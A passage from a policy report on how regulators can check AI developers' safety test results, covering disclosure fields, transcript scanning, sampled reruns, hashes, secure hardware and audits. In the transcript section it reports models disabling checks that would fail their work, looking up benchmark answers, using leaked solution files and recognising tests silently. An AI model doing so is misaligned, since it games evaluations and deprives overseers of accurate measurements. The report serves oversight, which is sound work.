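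Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Improperly pressuring employees who act for the agency can bring a civil penalty. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. By then, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that authority only in September 2025.

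### Which conditions suit AI tests

Five conditions recur in these fields, though in aviation some of them came only after the crashes.

| Condition | Chemicals and drugs | Banks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed in advance | Signed protocol, registered outcome | Model approved before use | Agreed certification plan |
| Preserved raw records | Original data and samples | Daily estimates and actual losses | Test data and safety assessments |
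| Power to inspect | Inspectors can copy laboratory records | Supervisors examine the model | FAA can review findings or take them back |
| Liability for false data | Penalties, disqualification | Penalties, loss of approval | Penalties, prosecution, loss of delegated authority |
| A limit on what a good result earns | A flawed study can show harm but may not count as proof of safety | Output floor | Some findings stay with the FAA |

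An AI developer could adopt a fixed plan now, even though testing methods are unsettled. Good Laboratory Practice exempts basic exploratory work, and a developer could likewise experiment freely with harnesses. Before a formal run, it would write down which harness it will use, with the version, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. A master schedule would list all the formal runs, so a developer that completed six and reported one would have to account for the other five.

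A plan can also lock in a weak test, just as a weak framework could pass an Illinois audit. Regulators could borrow the EPA's unequal treatment of flawed studies. If a model completes an attack in an unplanned run with a better harness, that is still evidence of danger, but if it fails in a run that broke the plan, that should not count as evidence of safety.

Records are easier to keep for AI tests than for tests on rats. The harness can save every transcript automatically, and a stored copy of the tested model would serve the same purpose as the sample a laboratory keeps from each batch. But the AI product keeps changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if any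 of those assumptions stops holding. European banks need their supervisor's permission to make a material change to an approved model, but an AI regulator that had to approve every new build or harness would soon fall behind.

Inspection and liability depend on what officials know. The FAA had ample legal power over Boeing but still missed the importance of MCAS, so the EU's right to demand access will achieve little unless its staff can recognise a weak harness. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. The AI laws described earlier punish misleading statements, but unless a developer had committed to a detailed test plan, it is harder to prove that it tested half-heartedly than that it invented a number.

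The output floor is the hardest condition to copy. It works because regulators have a second calculation that the bank does not control and that usually gives a more cautious result. AI testing has no accepted reference measurement of danger. A standard harness would not reliably correct an optimistic result, because it is often simpler than the developer's own and may elicit less capability. Regulators also cannot backtest predictions of catastrophe as they backtest predictions of trading losses, because catastrophes are rare and waiting for one is unacceptable.

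A regulator could still set a cruder limit by presuming that a new model is at least as dangerous as the developer's previous one. A low score could relax some safeguards, but others would stay in place whatever the score. The level would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is 72.5%, which countries agreed on after long negotiation.

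## How can a reported result be checked?

A regulator can check a developer's result by reading the report, looking through the records, repeating some of the tasks, demanding technical proof of what ran, or relying on auditors. The checks later in this list are generally stronger and more expensive. Careful reading is enough to catch a badly designed test, but it may take an audit to catch a well-prepared lie.

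### What a report has to disclose

Disclosure takes little effort because the developer already has the information. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators lists most of the details that a report needs, with exceptions for security and confidentiality. The table adds excluded runs, which the playbook does not list separately.

| Field | What the developer should state | A problem it can reveal |
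|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares models, estimates the most a model can do or tests safeguards | A score from a minimal standard harness offered as proof of safety |
| Model | Exact version, host and reasoning setting | The tested version never went on sale |
| Harness | Name, version, tools and memory rules | The harness deletes information the model needs |
| Budget | Tokens, steps, time and cost | The score was still rising at the limit |
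| Attempts | Number per task, and how they combine into a score | The best of five attempts presented as a typical result |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how many tasks the model refused | Refusals counted as inability |
| Excluded runs | Every run or task left out, and why | One convenient run chosen from six |
| Validity checks | How staff looked for cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks, and what they did about them | Cheating counted as success |

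The NAAIMES guide gives a practical way to fill in the field for excluded runs. Evaluators label each run's log with its purpose, so that nobody can later present a debugging run as the final test or exclude a final test by calling it debugging. The guide also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

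STREAM, published by McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, is the most detailed reporting standard, but it covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its checklist has 28 items, some of which are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automatic grading. Under the checklist, a developer should state, for example, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which safeguards were active, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

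*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None gave example questions, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

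One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology, so o3 looked no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had apparently hidden an improvement in a dangerous field. (OpenAI's report came out before the recommendation, so the company had not ignored it.)

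Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test, however, the experts had answered a harder version. An official reading the original chart would have seen that Gemini was improving, but not that it already matched experts.

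The comparison covers three reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM, so current reports may be better. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people assess most tests independently and asked the companies to comment on their judgements. Their sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because they chose companies that already disclosed more than most.

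Official American guidance is unfinished. NIST released its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, as a first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The NAAIMES guide, published in July, still relied on that draft. AI 800-2 covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and written for technical staff, so a regulator could borrow from it but could not punish a developer for ignoring it. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. It concerns uplift, or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan an attack.

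Disclosure cannot reveal a false entry, because the regulator sees only what the developer wrote, but it makes lying riskier. If a developer states that it excluded no runs and an employee reveals six, an attorney general has a specific false statement to prosecute. A report that never mentions excluded runs would be much harder to challenge.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts show what happened in each attempt, so they can reveal mistakes the developer did not notice. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates alone can hide important differences. A model that fails because it cannot find a weakness in a server gets the same score as one that finds the weakness and then runs out of steps.

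Some errors raise a model's score. According to NAAIMES, models have searched the web for benchmark answers, disabled the checks that would have failed their work, and found solution files left in the test environment. Other errors lower the score, such as software bugs and refusals, which AISI mentions as failures that may not reflect what a model can do. In a hazard test, a regulator should therefore read failed attempts at least as carefully as successful ones, especially since the developer has little reason to.

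Nobody can read every transcript of a large test. If each took 20 minutes, 1,000 would take one person more than eight working weeks. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with its British counterpart on using other AI models as scanners. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Staff put the logs into a common format and read a small sample to learn what tends to go wrong.
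2. They write a precise question for the scanner, such as whether the model looked up the answer instead of working it out.
3. They run the scanner on transcripts that people have already labelled, and revise the question until the two mostly agree.
4. They scan the full set, read the transcripts that the scanner flags, and correct the score or rerun the affected tasks.

A scanner has to agree very closely with human readers before it can replace them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating. A scanner that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 45 transcripts with cheating and about 48 without. Deducting every flagged success would make the score too low. A person could correct this by reading the 93 flagged transcripts in about four days, but would still miss the five cases of cheating that the scanner didn't flag.

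Transcripts also give clues to under-elicitation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone cannot show whether the model would solve more tasks with more engineering. If half of the failed attempts ended at the step limit while the model was still making progress, a higher limit would probably help. A reader can't tell from the transcripts how much it would help, and may not notice that the harness lacked a useful tool.

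The check depends on getting all the transcripts unaltered, and a developer could withhold a run or edit a log. Readers also learn little from the transcripts of a model that hides its reasons, since NAAIMES notes that a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. But inventing hundreds of consistent transcripts would take much more effort than changing one number in a report, and a regulator could detect the fake transcripts by running some of the same tasks.

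### Repeating part of the test

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10% of the tasks in a large hazard suite. The regulator draws 50 tasks at random and runs the model on them in the developer's harness, with the same budget. It expects about five successes and decides in advance to investigate if there are 11 or more.

In the simplest model, each of the *n* tasks has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance of *c* or more successes is then

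P(*X* ≥ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from *c* to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *n*. 11 is the lowest threshold that an accurate report would reach less than 1% of the time. For 200 tasks, the lowest such threshold is 31.

| True success rate | Chance of investigating: 50 tasks, 11 or more successes | Chance of investigating: 200 tasks, 31 or more successes |
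|---|---|---|
| 10%, as reported | 0.9% | 0.95% |
| 15% | 12% | 45% |
| 20% | 42% | 96% |
| 30% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

With 50 tasks, the regulator would usually fail to detect that a developer had reported half the true figure. With 200 tasks, it would almost always detect this, but it would still miss a true figure of 15% more often than not. Repeating the evaluation on a small set of tasks can therefore expose a grossly false report, but it can't confirm that a report is accurate.

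A regulator that could afford only 50 tasks might lower the threshold to nine, which would catch a true rate of 20% about 69% of the time but also trigger investigations of about 6% of accurate reports. That seems a good trade if an investigation starts with reading some transcripts, but a bad one if it starts with a public accusation. At the roughly $10 per run that Britain's institute paid for its larger cyber tests, 200 runs would cost around $2,000, probably much less than the staff time needed to get the harness working.

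The simple model fails if tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 200 tasks came in 40 groups of five, and the AI always solved all or none of the tasks in a group. The regulator would then have only 40 independent results, and an accurate report of 10% would trigger an investigation about 10% of the time, not 0.95%. NIST's AI 800-3 applies more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 language models and finds that they often measure uncertainty more precisely. A regulator could also avoid part of the problem by drawing one task from each group.

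The draw should come after the developer has submitted its results. If the developer knew the 50 tasks beforehand, it could test those honestly and misreport the rest. The developer should also submit the outcome of every task, so that the regulator can compare its own transcripts with the developer's wherever the outcomes differ.

The choice of harness determines what a repeat can show. Rerunning the test with the developer's harness checks the developer's honesty and competence, because an accurate figure should come out about the same. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says that such replication often turns up coding errors or shows that a small change in the prompt changes the result. But a rerun with the same harness can't expose a weak test, because if the harness loses a password the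 model needs, it will lose it for the regulator too.

Rerunning an evaluation in a different harness tests robustness, meaning whether the conclusion holds when the method changes. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 10% of tasks, and a regulator runs the model in both the developer's harness and its own. If the model solves 10% in the developer's harness and 30% in the regulator's, the developer reported its result accurately but was wrong to treat it as reassuring. If the model solves 30% in both, the developer has to explain its original figure. A regulator that used only its own harness would see 30% in either case and could not tell whether the developer's test was weak or its report was false.

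Some official assessments already combine the evaluator's own tests with the developer's results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists both among its sources.

### Proving which model and harness ran

A repeated test is still misleading if the developer supplies a different model. Several techniques could show that the stated model and harness produced a result, without requiring the regulator to trust the developer.

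The easiest check is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file. A developer could send the regulator hashes of the model's weights, the harness and the transcripts before the regulator draws its tasks. If the developer later replaced a transcript, its hash would no longer match. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer sent the hash, so a transcript that was false from the start would pass.

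Secure hardware can link the files to an actual run:

1. The developer loads the model, the harness and the tasks into a protected area of a processor, which other software on the machine cannot read or change.
2. The processor calculates a hash of everything loaded there.
3. It signs the hash and the test result with a secret key that depends on one built into the chip.
4. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the one it expected.

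Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The prototype let the developer keep its weights hidden from the tester and the tester keep its questions hidden from the developer. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of protection slowed typical queries on NVIDIA's H100 chip by less than 7%, and slowed the larger models they tried by almost nothing. A frontier model is harder to protect because it may run on many chips, and its harness calls tools on other machines. The proof doesn't cover what happens on any machine outside the protected area.

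The larger weakness is that developers often control the hardware. TEE.fail, a paper from October 2025, reports an attack that defeated the protection in recent Intel and AMD server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer testing in its own data centre would have. A regulator that wanted to rely on secure hardware would therefore need to inspect the machines or put them at a neutral site.

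A cryptographic proof lets a regulator check a model's output without trusting a chip or seeing the weights. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that a model with a given hash, reading a given text, would produce a given output. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The proof was under 200 kilobytes. If each step of an 80-step hazard task needed one such proof, a single attempt would take up to 20 hours to prove, and frontier models are probably far larger. Faster methods may change this, but for now a regulator could more realistically demand proofs for a few randomly chosen steps.

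A regulator can use statistical tests to check for model substitution with only ordinary access. It sends the same prompts many times to two services and checks whether the answers follow the same pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this method to compare 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found detectable differences in the answers from 11 of them. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting the changes tried, such as compressed weights.

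A regulator could save a few thousand answers during an official test and compare them with the answers the product on sale gives to the same prompts. This would probably have exposed Meta's use of a different Llama 4 version on LMArena. But a difference does not prove bad faith, because an updated filter or a new standing instruction can also change the answers. A developer that recognised the comparison prompts could also defeat the check by sending them to the tested model and all other prompts to a different one.

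These techniques verify what was run, but not whether the test was good. Volkswagen's cars would have passed an equivalent check, because the cars tested in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars customers drove.

### Audits and the argument over flexibility

An auditor can ask whether the developer ran other tests and why it stopped, which no single score shows. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to private information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, because risk also depends on security and management.

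Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much an outsider still has to take on trust, using a scale separate from the three levels of model access described earlier. AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, is a time-limited audit of a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. They consider this the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. An AAL-2 audit uses more private information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

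AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception. Every audit available today therefore leaves some possibility that the company has deceived its auditor, and a regulator should consider this when reading a clean AAL-1 report. The technical proofs just described could help reduce that possibility, since an auditor would no longer have to rely on the company's claim about which model ran.

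The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for a more flexible approach. It says that few outside organisations can do this work securely, that no technical standards exist for tests of dangerous capabilities, and that assessors' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. It adds that internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do. The forum therefore favours deciding when to involve outsiders, and how deeply, according to where their work is most likely to be informative. A limited check may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model close to the threshold might justify independent methods as well.

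It makes sense to audit more dangerous models more thoroughly, since giving every minor release the same audit would waste scarce experts' time. But as with the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, the developer's own test, which may be weak, helps determine how closely outsiders look. A regulator could keep the flexibility and remove most of this circularity by letting an outsider set the depth of the review, or by auditing a few low-scoring models at random.

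The two sides also disagree about methods. The forum describes a process it calls confirmation, in which an assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria. Some of that group work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain influence from compulsory audits, which the forum's members would have to undergo.

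### Cost, secrecy and who pays

Brundage and colleagues accept that costs rise with the level of assurance and that automation will remove only part of them. For a company that spends billions on computing, delay and staff time probably matter more than the audit fee, especially in the last weeks before a launch. The fee would burden smaller developers more, which is a reason to reserve the deeper audits for the most advanced models.

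The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and the harness may be commercially valuable. The forum adds that exact replication may be impossible if it depends on private technology the company cannot safely share. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise for elicitation, in which the developer publishes what it can and gives the rest to an independent reviewer, who states publicly whether the work followed good practice.

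Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for audits. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on company premises, and an AI system could summarise documents that no outsider may see. The public would get a shortened version of the report that goes to the board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The AI summaries are the weakest of these ideas, because the company's own model might write them, and the auditor would then be relying on the system under investigation.

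An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the findings, which removes the most obvious incentive, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for all large developers to contribute to a fund and for a public body to choose each developer's auditor. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment, but philanthropy may not be enough to fund regular audits of every frontier developer.

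### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months, with continuing access to its staff, systems and unreleased models. Embedding is the most direct way to find a discarded harness or an unreported run, because an evaluator who attends meetings may hear that a team got three times the reported score with a better set of tools. A visiting auditor has to know which record to ask for.

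In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither pledge changes how much trust a particular test result deserves until outsiders know who the evaluators are, which records and models they can see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

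METR's work with four developers in early 2026 gives some idea of what to expect, but the companies had a say in how METR used their confidential evidence. A regulator would want firmer terms, including the right for evaluators to report to officials without the company's approval.

Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may come to rely on its judgement, which is also a risk with Hungary's proposal for EU safety teams. Rotating them every year or so would help, though each new person would need time to learn the company's systems. A regulator could also have a separate team repeat a random sample of tasks in a harness that the embedded evaluators did not help build.
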